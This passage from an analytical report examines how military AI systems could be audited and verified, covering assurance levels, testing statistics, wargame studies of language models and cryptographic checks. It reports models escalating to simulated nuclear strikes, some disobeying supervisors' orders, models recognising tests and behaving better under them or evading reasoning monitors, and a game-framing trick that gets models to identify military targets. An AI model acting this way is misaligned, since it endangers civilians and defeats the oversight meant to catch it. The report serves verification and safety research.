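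Under Kwik's scheme, approval would always be provisional. Units would track harm to civilians, share reports with one another and send them up the chain of command. Commanders could restrict or suspend a system immediately, while the legal reviewers decided whether their earlier approval still stood.

Sharing error reports matters because one unit may see too few errors to recognise a pattern. Suppose a flaw raises the average number of misidentifications per platoon from 0.05 to 0.3 a month. A single platoon has only about a 4% chance of seeing two or more in a month. A headquarters that collects reports from 20 platoons can expect six a month, up from one. If it investigates whenever it receives at least four in a month, it will detect the flaw about 85% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal months, assuming the errors are independent. Allies that fly the same drone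 could detect the flaw sooner by combining their reports.

Kwik presents all this as good practice, not as an existing legal duty, and concedes that it would take staff and surveillance aircraft away from other tasks. He also assumes that the military is acting in good faith. A state that wanted to avoid awkward findings could choose not to look for them, so an international agreement would have to specify what data states must collect as well as what they must report.

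### Degrees of independence

Six kinds of examiner could assess the same drone. The table compares what each could probably see and what might bias its judgment.

| Examiner | Likely access | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data, failed tests and the engineers who built it | Profits from the sale and wants the next contract |
| Another military office | Test ranges, operators and classified data, though the supplier may hold back trade secrets | Shares a budget and leaders with the people who want the drone |
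| National auditor or legislature | Documents and testimony that it can demand by law, but rarely the running model | Has political reasons to criticise or protect the government, and shares its wish to hide weaknesses from rivals |
| Ally | Whatever the owner agrees to share, probably more if both operate the drone | May depend on the owner for protection or weapons |
| Rival | Only what a treaty grants, plus its own intelligence | Gains from discovering weaknesses and from making accusations |
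| International body | Whatever its agreement with the state grants | Relies on member governments for money, staff and access |

The examiners who know most about the drone generally have the strongest reasons to approve it. An international auditor could choose which tests in the developer's logs to repeat, much as nuclear inspectors choose which items on a plant's list to measure. If the new results matched the logged ones, the auditor would have some reason to trust the rest of the logs, but the check would not cover tests the developer hadn't recorded.

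### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. The levels were written for companies that build the most advanced AI, but they also help to show what a military would have to offer auditors.

| Level | Access | What auditors could detect | What could still escape them |
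|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months of sending queries to several versions of a system, with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months of partial access to the system's inner workings, samples of its logs, and staff interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of good results | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
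| 3, high | Years of full access to models, training data and records of computing use, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment and undisclosed large training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply |
| 4, very high | Continuous monitoring with tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in cryptography |

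By January 2026, auditors had carried out early pilots at level 1. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They considered level 4 not yet feasible, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They estimated very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. A military audit would probably cost more, because the auditors would need secure premises and would have to examine weapons as well as software.

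A military could plausibly offer an ally level 1 or 2 for a system that both operate or that the ally is considering buying. The ally could repeat some of the owner's tests and check that the model in service is the one that was tested. Level 3 would expose the model's weights and most of its weaknesses, so it seems realistic only for close allies that develop a system together.

A level 1 audit by a rival would serve neither side well. The auditors would take the owner's statements largely at face value, which would not reassure anyone who suspected cheating. An auditor who could send queries to a target-recognition model could also search for images that fool it. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes are very high, and they suggest level 4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. But level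 4 would let inspectors examine model weights, training data and the settings of systems in use, which are among the things a military would least want a rival to see. A military might still offer a rival evidence as strong as level 4 provides for one narrow claim, such as that a warning model has no link to the launch system, if inspectors could check it without seeing everything else.

### Clearances and operational knowledge

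One objection to outside audits is that the auditors would lack the security clearances to see the important evidence and the operational experience to understand it. For example, a machine-learning specialist may not know what a radar operator normally sees or how long an officer needs to check a target.

Supporters of third-party auditing reply that no single auditor needs all this knowledge. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to assemble specialists from different organisations and take responsibility for the result. Former employees of an AI company could fill narrow technical roles in an audit of it, and retired officers could do the same in a military audit. The IAEA's team in South Africa similarly included nuclear-weapons specialists.

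Brundage and colleagues point to methods that companies already use to protect secrets. Auditors can work on the owner's premises, use only monitored computers, or divide the evidence so that nobody sees all of it. Special computing environments can also let auditors test a model without seeing it or revealing the tests to its owner. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only with small systems not in commercial use. For level 4, Brundage and colleagues accept that some auditors may need security clearances and that governments would probably have to take part.

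These replies are persuasive if the auditor is national, and fairly persuasive if it comes from an ally, since allied governments already clear some of each other's staff. They are weaker if the auditor comes from a rival state. The host state grants clearances and can withdraw them, so a rival would doubt any inspector who held one, and the host would be very unlikely to clear the rival's own officers.

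Auditors need more operational knowledge to check some claims than others. They need none to check that a drone carries the registered software, but a great deal to judge whether ten seconds is long enough to review a target.

Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An armed force can nearly always cite secrecy, so a military agreement would have to specify which refusals are acceptable and what other evidence the state must provide instead.

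## What tests can show about an AI model's behaviour

Even if an armed force gave an auditor full access to its model, including the weights and training data, and unlimited time, the auditor would still struggle to say how the model would behave in a crisis. American inspectors could check a closed Soviet missile canister without relying on Soviet statements, because warheads emit neutrons. Model weights are a long list of numbers with no comparable physical signal, and nobody can yet read them and reliably tell a model that will urge restraint from one that will urge attack.

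Fujimoto and Benz base their argument on the lack of this signature. They argue that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and that if a model deceived its supervisors and attacked against their orders, nobody could detect it. In their view, no arms control agreement could realistically work if both sides relied on such models.

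Fujimoto and Benz are largely right about prediction, as the 2026 experiments show, but their claim about detection is too strong. An attack has to pass through networks, radios and launchers, where other equipment can record and block it. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators convincing records of an ally's confirmations while ignoring those confirmations in its reasoning. The operators could not see that reasoning, but a separate device could stop any order that lacked their approval.

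Arms control has never depended on predicting decisions. Inspectors at Soviet missile bases counted what a commander had available to fire, without knowing whether he would fire it. An auditor of AI could similarly examine what a system can do, whatever its model recommends. This approach works best where the model's output would trigger an action and worst where the output is advice, because a person who finds the advice convincing may carry it out.

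Fujimoto and Benz also propose research into whether the dangers of military AI rise with the compute behind it, a physical quantity that inspectors could measure instead. The cheap processors that guide attack drones are evidence against such a link, though it may hold for larger systems.

An auditor has four kinds of evidence about the model and the software around it: ordinary behavioural tests, deliberate attacks on the model, inspection of the model's internal workings, and mathematical proof about the software.

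### Counting clean trials

In a behavioural test, the auditor gives the model inputs and records what it does. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to

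p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. That is a weak result for a system that officers consult 1,000 times a year, since a 1% rate would mean ten failures a year. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the auditor needs about 4.7 million trials to show the same one-in-a-million limit.

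Three million trials would be impossible for a missile but feasible for software. If each took ten seconds, 100 machines would finish in three and a half days. It is harder to make the trials independent and to draw the test cases at random from the situations the system will meet in service. No one can take a random sample of future nuclear crises, so experts write scenarios and then vary them. A model tends to treat variants of the same scenario alike, so those trials may not be independent.

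In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models what a government should do in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each scenario appeared many times, with different countries and added sentences. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never chose to use nuclear weapons. If that record consisted of 10,000 independent answers, the 95% upper limit on the model's rate of nuclear use would be 0.03%. But if the answers within each scenario always agreed, the 76 escalation scenarios would amount to only 76 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The correct limit is presumably between the two. Jensen and colleagues therefore treat the scenario, not the answer, as their unit of analysis.

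Even the 4% limit applies only to situations like those 76. A new kind of sensor, an unfamiliar enemy tactic or a longer conversation could produce a different rate.

Random trials are an even less reliable guide when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose one radar pattern in a billion makes a warning model report an attack that is not happening. Three million random trials would have about a 0.3% chance of including such a pattern. An enemy who discovered one could send it whenever it was useful. It would also work on every copy of the model at once, since the copies share the same weights, while a trick that fools one radar operator may not fool the next.

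### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the best-known early study of how language models handle a crisis, tested five models by having them run invented nations in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not prevent this.

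Those models are now old, but more studies appeared in 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through whole crises. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for one decision at the end of a scripted confrontation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) changed the rules of a single game to see the effect. The largest study is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which Scale AI presented on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).

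| Study | Models | Scenarios and runs | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games in 7 crisis scenarios, 329 turns in all | Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games |
| Touchent | 9 | 3 scenarios in 4 languages, 30 runs of each combination per model | Launch rates ranged from 0% to 100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 380,560 answers | Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers, and nuclear use in under 2% |
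| League and Dawson | AI players on two sides | 3 versions of a border crisis, a few runs of each | The players avoided war until one side received an explicit objective |

The rates differ widely, even between closely related models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, but its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons 12 of the 14 times it led a country in Payne's games. The next version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, launched in 40% of Touchent's English-language runs and none of the Japanese ones, in a scenario where its side was already winning.

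Some of the difference in results may reflect changes between model versions, but the tests were also very different. Jensen and colleagues gave the models five options and no goal. Payne's models competed for territory over many turns. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and that the enemy could not retaliate, and did not mention civilians in the prompt. The experiment made launching the winning move to measure whether a model would hold back anyway. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

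In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons about one time in six, but when the scenario had a deadline, it used them every time. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

Some figures from the games reflect the games' rules as much as the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accident rule raised to the maximum. Gemini 3 Flash made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) highlights a much higher figure than the rates in the table, but that figure covers alerts and threats as well as attacks.

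League and Dawson expected their AI players to escalate a border dispute, but at first the players found ways out of it, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that escalation may come more from a game's objectives than from any lasting tendency in the models. Other researchers blame the training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson concede that a few runs cannot settle the matter, particularly as their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

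A model may also answer the same question differently when asked again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an auditor who asks five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it.

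### From a game to a fielded system

These studies all tested general-purpose models, not military systems in service. The tests did not include classified data, the instructions a defence ministry would give, or the officers who would read the output. Jensen and colleagues say that a model set up with particular instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs its own evaluation.

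Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of escalation answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' policies, and nobody can tell whether either figure is high without a panel of experts answering the same questions. An earlier study they cite compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

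In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot serve as a safety case, meaning a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use. One of his worries is that a language model often acts as both player and referee. Its output then determines both what a government attempts and what happens next, so researchers may attribute an escalation to the player when the referee caused it.

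Matlin's distinction seems right. A nuclear strike in a game shows that a model can recommend one under those conditions, but fifty peaceful games show only that it stayed peaceful in those fifty. The finding most likely to carry over to fielded systems is that the results change easily. Deadlines, objectives, language and the country in question all affected them, so an auditor should vary all four, testing the complete system with the people who normally operate it.

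### When a model recognises a test

In October 2025, Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when its developers were testing it, and sometimes told them so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, explains how it can make test results unreliable. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

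Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how models' answers change when they are told they are being tested. He asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, with ten repetitions. He then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a decrease for every model.

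The factors that influenced the answers changed too. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. This was mostly because success and public support lost influence, rather than because the models consistently gave more weight to civilians. Chupilkin does not claim that any model was deceiving him. His sentence was also a much more obvious cue than the hints from which a model might work out for itself that it was being tested. But an inspectorate that announced its purpose could end up measuring how models behave when they are told they are being inspected.

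Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was only about two months older. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects that later models in the series will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

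Even a perfect score is hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test built around difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. A few days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company expanded the limitations section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The section now says that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

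Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing such remarks had little or no effect on the answers. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

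An auditor who cannot tell which case applies may have to withhold a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The IAEA similarly reports when it cannot draw a conclusion about a country. Chupilkin suggests a more practical approach, which is to run the same test openly and in disguise and report the difference. To disguise a test of a warning model, an auditor could replay recorded sensor data through the normal channels, if the host state allowed it.

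### Attacking the model and looking inside it

In adversarial testing, skilled people try to make a model fail, though doing so often takes little skill. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. About half of the commercial models identified military targets as soon as the researchers asked, and almost all did when the researchers said it was for a game. Touchent used the same trick because several models refused a direct question about a nuclear strike but answered when it was presented as a move in a board game.

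One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A month of failed attacks is much harder to interpret, because the result depends on who the attackers were and what they thought to try. The 3/n formula does not apply, because the attackers do not choose their attacks at random. A rival's general staff would also suspect that the testers had stopped too early or withheld their best attacks.

Looking inside the model could reduce guesswork. As a model turns an input into an output, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers look for activation patterns that accompany a particular idea, such as "this is a test", then strengthen or suppress them to see what changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. They then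 adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

An auditor would want a tool like that, but Hua and colleagues had created the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. In an unfamiliar military model, an auditor could find one pattern linked to test recognition and miss another. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a military would be very reluctant to give a rival.

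### The launch order and the human key

A nuclear-armed state might claim that the model in its warning system never gives escalatory advice. It might also claim that no launch order leaves the system without a human key.

A claim that a model will never give escalatory advice covers every input it might receive. A warning report with 40 fields and ten possible values in each has 10^40 versions, far too many to test. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as escalatory. An officer who recommends putting bombers on alert may see it as deterrence, while the other side sees preparation for an attack. Proving the claim would require a precise definition, and even with one, there is no known way to prove it about a large language model.

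Suppose a small program controls the only route from an AI model to a launch transmitter. It passes on a launch message only if two officers have signed it digitally, using keys on separate devices that the model cannot reach. Engineers can describe the program's behaviour mathematically and prove that no unsigned message gets through, without understanding the model. Because the proof covers every possible input, including one written by an enemy, it holds even if the model is faulty or deceptive.

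Proofs of this kind exist for real software. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the work on tools and methods. Such proofs should require less human labour as AI takes over more of the work.

A proof applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold. The hardware must behave as the proof assumes, signatures must be impossible to forge, and there must be no other route to the transmitter. Inspectors would have to check for other routes by tracing cables and permissions through the building, much as IAEA inspectors compare a plant with its drawings. They would also need evidence that the program they examined is the one in use.

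The gate also does not stop the model from misleading the officers who hold the keys. Suppose the model wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000. If the officers check other sensors and believe only one false report in 100, they will be deceived about once in 2,700 years. If they have come to trust the model and believe half of its false reports, they will be deceived about once in 55 years. An auditor would therefore also need to test the officers, perhaps by feeding false warnings into exercises and recording how often they notice.

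### How long a result lasts

Recent tests of a commercial model show how much a result can depend on the surrounding system. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared several versions that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. In one set of tests, which requested help with evading biological screening, the versions with full production safeguards refused every time, while an early version without the separate filtering software rarely refused. Two auditors, one testing only the bare model and the other only the complete product, would have reached opposite conclusions that were each correct for what they tested.

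The result for the bare model was soon out of date. SecureBio gained access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request even without the filters. Updates can also make a model worse. OpenAI says in the GPT-6.2 system card that it had to adjust how its new models handle high-risk requests after they became easier to manipulate.

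A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In one of Touchent's experiments, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. This would not have triggered a new audit under an agreement that required one only when the weights changed, so an agreement would also need to cover changes to the model's instructions, data sources, tools and filters.

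Computers could repeat automated tests after every change. If a system were updated weekly and each update needed 3 million trials, that would be 156 million trials a year, which is feasible. Adversarial testing and exercises with officers take people and time, and repeating them every week would soon exhaust both. The Pentagon's planned missile-warning software, whose components must be independently upgradable, could change more than once a week.

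A proof about the launch gate would still hold after most of these updates, because it makes no assumptions about the model. Engineers could replace the model every week without redoing the proof, as long as the gate and the connections around it stayed the same. States that wanted a lasting audit would therefore do well to keep the gate small, change it rarely, and base their firmest promises on it. Any finding about the model's advice would have to expire on a set date or at the next update.

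## Checking a system without seeing its secrets

A host state that agreed to an audit of its early-warning model would still refuse to hand over the weights, the training data or the rules for raising an alarm, because a rival could use them to work out which launches the system might miss. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI agreements in general. Each extra check may expose something valuable, so a host that limits exposure leaves inspectors with some doubt. Better analytical tools help inspectors detect violations, but also infer things the host never agreed to reveal.

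Computer scientists have several ways to prove a statement about data without showing the data. Each requires trust in something, such as a chip, a guarded room, mathematics or the people who built the system. Rival governments would accept some of these more readily than others.

### Hashes

Each fingerprint in a register of military models would be a cryptographic hash, a code typically 64 characters long that a computer can calculate from a file of any size. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so a host can publish the hash of a secret model. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10^77.

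A rival may be able to guess the contents of a small file from its hash. Suppose the host publishes the hash of a settings file that contains only the confidence level at which the model raises an alarm. A rival could compute the hashes of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the host adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeps the number secret.

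Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not how either behaves. A mismatch does not prove cheating. Engineers often compress a model to fit the machine that will run it, and the compressed version has a new hash even if its answers hardly change. Scher and Thiergart discuss signed audit trails that would record such changes and let inspectors confirm that a fielded model descends from the tested one. Software developers already keep records like this, but they usually don't have to convince someone who suspects them of falsification.

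Hashing is a mature technology, but an inspector who reads a hash off the host's screen must trust the host's claim that it came from the model in use.

### Signed records from chips

A chip can supply better evidence if it contains a secret key that its owner cannot read. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it is loading and signs the result with the key. The inspector receives a signed statement that a program with that hash started on a genuine chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Some AI chips combine this with confidential computing, which is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading data while it is being processed.

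Researchers have built working systems of this kind. In the AI service described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the software that runs the model starts only after the graphics processor has passed its checks. Users rely on the service to examine the processor, but an inspectorate would want to examine it itself.

A signature made at start-up does not show what happened afterwards. *INTCC* (2026) describes a design in which the protected software also records its run, and the signed hardware report includes the record's hash. This lets an auditor confirm, without reading the data, that the run followed an agreed policy, but it does not prove that the whole program worked correctly.

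*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers secure hardware better suited to limited checks on one processor than to training runs across thousands. It bases this on an earlier account of what the chips supported, and notes that Nvidia planned to extend the protection to larger groups of processors. With or without that extension, a warning model that runs on a few processors is easier to check this way than a large training run.

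Rivals would also worry about who made the chip. Chinese inspectors might have to rely on a signature from an American processor, and American inspectors on one from a Huawei processor. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 security flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protective technologies, and note that manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing four million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

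### A computer that both sides have checked

Rivals could set up a separate computer for inspections to avoid relying on the host's chips. The host would supply its model and the inspectors their tests, and the computer would show only an agreed result, like the red and green lights of the Trilateral Initiative.

Baker and colleagues divide responsibility for such a computer between the inspectors and the host. The inspectors supply, guard and operate it, which gives them reason to believe its results. The host controls the room around it, blocks radio signals, checks people as they leave and limits how much data goes out. The inspectors can also repeat a calculation on processors from different suppliers. If an American chip and a Chinese chip give the same answer, a hidden flaw could have changed that answer only if it affected both chips in the same way.

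Comparing results from different chips requires repeatable arithmetic. AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, so two machines may produce slightly different results even when no one is cheating. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating a model's output exactly and a remedy for each, such as whole-number arithmetic.

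The two sides also have to decide how to run the tests. A fixed program reveals the least, but its designers must anticipate every useful question. Human inspectors can follow up on a surprising answer, but they will remember what they saw. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments might jointly build an AI system to carry out the tests and report only its conclusion. Its operators could erase its memory afterwards, but both governments would first have to trust the testing system.

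### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets inspectors check which model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The host publishes the hash of its weights, and an inspector chooses a test question. The host runs the model and returns the answer with a short mathematical proof that the answer came from the weights with that hash. The inspector's computer checks the proof and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. A host that used a different model would have no practical way to produce a valid proof. The inspectors have to trust the mathematics and the checking program, which they can write themselves.

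These proofs take a lot of computing time. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo needed just under 15 minutes to generate a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,000 one-pass tests would take one machine about ten days. That might be acceptable for a modest model that gives yes-or-no warnings, but not for a very large model that writes long assessments.

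*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Two models whose outputs differ enough must also differ in their internal activity, so checking that activity can reveal that one model has been substituted for another. Inspectors could detect a substitute model that behaves very differently, but they might miss one that differs only in a rare kind of crisis, which is the case that matters most for early warning.

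The same paper describes an arrangement in which two computers run the model and at least one computes and reports correctly. If their answers differ, a referee narrows the disagreement to a single step and checks that step. The referee halves the range each round, so it could search a trillion steps in about 40 rounds. Two rival states could each supply one computer, but both machines would need the model's weights and would have to stay in a secure room.

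### Network monitoring and re-running

Inspectors of a large data centre want to know what the whole site has been doing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing devices on every data cable between the site and the outside world. The devices hash the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes, while the host stores the data. The inspectors can later pick any hash and require the host to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer compares it with the declared work.

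The devices work without a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can watch what the other's equipment does. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

Nobody has built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They assume that guards and other physical checks have ruled out any other way for data to leave the building. Even then, they estimate that in the worst case a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inspectors could conclude that large undeclared flows were unlikely, but they couldn't rule out that a model had left.

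Inspectors can also check the host's training records by repeating part of the training. The host saves copies of the model at intervals during training and keeps the data and settings it used. The inspectors choose some intervals at random. A trusted computer starts from one saved copy, repeats the training and compares its result with the next copy. A match supports the host's records for that interval. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors need evidence that the host could not have produced the records without doing the training, and it is unclear which tests would be enough.

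Power meters provide cruder evidence, because a small undeclared job would fall within their measurement error.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who worked on a system may know that a declaration is false even if every instrument reading matches it. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the host could not tell who had reported something. Employees could use a supervised computer to read the parts of the declaration about their own work, then tell the inspectors whether those parts were accurate. The inspectors would not see the declaration itself.

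Relying on insiders to report a violation works best when many people know about it. If each of 300 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, but a military could restrict a warning model to a small team with security clearances. Members of that team might also face prison for speaking to foreign inspectors, so an agreement would have to make it legal for them to give narrow, specified answers.

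Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their reliability is uncertain because the host may choose loyal staff or intimidate others. National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the host's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But as with challenge inspections, an agency may not want to reveal its sources.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What inspectors must trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
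|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A file that stays with the host | A short code | The device that reads the file | In everyday civilian use |
| Signed chip record | The software that a chip loads | A signed statement of what started or ran | The chip's design, manufacture and secret key | Available, but probably not secure against a state |
| Jointly checked computer | The host's model and the inspectors' tests | Pass or fail | The hardware and the security of the room | Small pilots of related technology |
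| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret weights, their published hash and a test question | An answer and a proof of its origin | The mathematics and the checking program | Practical for some smaller models |
| Network monitoring | Traffic in and out of a data centre | Hashes that inspectors can query later | Physical control of all other routes out | Detailed design |
| Re-running sampled work | Saved models, data and settings | Match or mismatch | The computer that repeats the work | Research methods, with no trusted site to run them |
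| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Testimony | Employees' honesty and freedom to speak | Usable now if the host agrees |

### Six layers and several years of research

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers:

- security features inside AI chips;
- taps on network cables;
- sensors for quantities such as power use, combined with re-running sampled work;
- whistleblower programmes;
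- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Each layer, if fully developed, should check compliance with an agreement on its own, so inspectors could still detect a violation if another layer failed. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every problem they had identified. But they expect that states could get around the first three layers until much more research is done. Engineers need to develop tamper-proof enclosures and secure chip designs, build small trusted computing sites, and find a way to tell from tapped data whether a site ran only its declared work. Expert teams would then have to test the results by trying to defeat them.

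The six layers may also provide less protection than six independent layers would, because whistleblower programmes, interviews and some intelligence work depend on the same employees. A state that kept those employees silent would weaken all three.

Scher and Thiergart study three policy goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that test results are authentic. The last is closest to a military audit, because inspectors must establish that the model they tested is the one in use. In November 2024, they estimated how long the methods would take to design and put in place. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would take less than a year. Using secure hardware to confirm that a tested model was the deployed one would take one to four years, re-running a sample of the work one to five, and building a data centre that both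 sides trusted one to six. For agreements on how models behave, such as never carrying out a military first strike, they gave a range of one to 100 years and added a question mark.

These estimates assume political backing comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of them. Baker and colleagues record $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of hardware devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range, which is far less than such backing would imply.

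Progress since then has mostly been in more detailed designs and laboratory software. None of the 2026 systems described here has been through a trial between rival governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that evaders could use published verification research as a guide. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details so that outsiders can find flaws, and keeping others confidential.

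### Weapons and isolated networks

Most of this research is about large data centres, which have a clear boundary, heavy power use and many employees. Nobody has publicly tried most of the techniques on weapons or isolated command networks.

A small attack drone may have one cheap processor with no secure key, and no network cables to tap. Hashing could still work if inspectors chose drones at random from storage and watched technicians read out the software. If 5% of a large stock carried unregistered software, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The finding would hold only until someone loaded new software, perhaps just before a mission.

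States isolate their command networks to keep out foreign equipment, which would include an inspector's monitoring device. Scher and Thiergart advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspections expose less. A warning model, though, has to be inspected at the military site itself. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their technical comparison of verification methods, but it would probably be the first objection to inspecting a command centre.

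One compromise would be to test the model in a separate building and have inspectors visit the command centre only to compare hashes. Under managed access, the inspectors could choose one of several identical servers, and the host could move it to an empty room before they read the hash.

### An audit of the early-warning model

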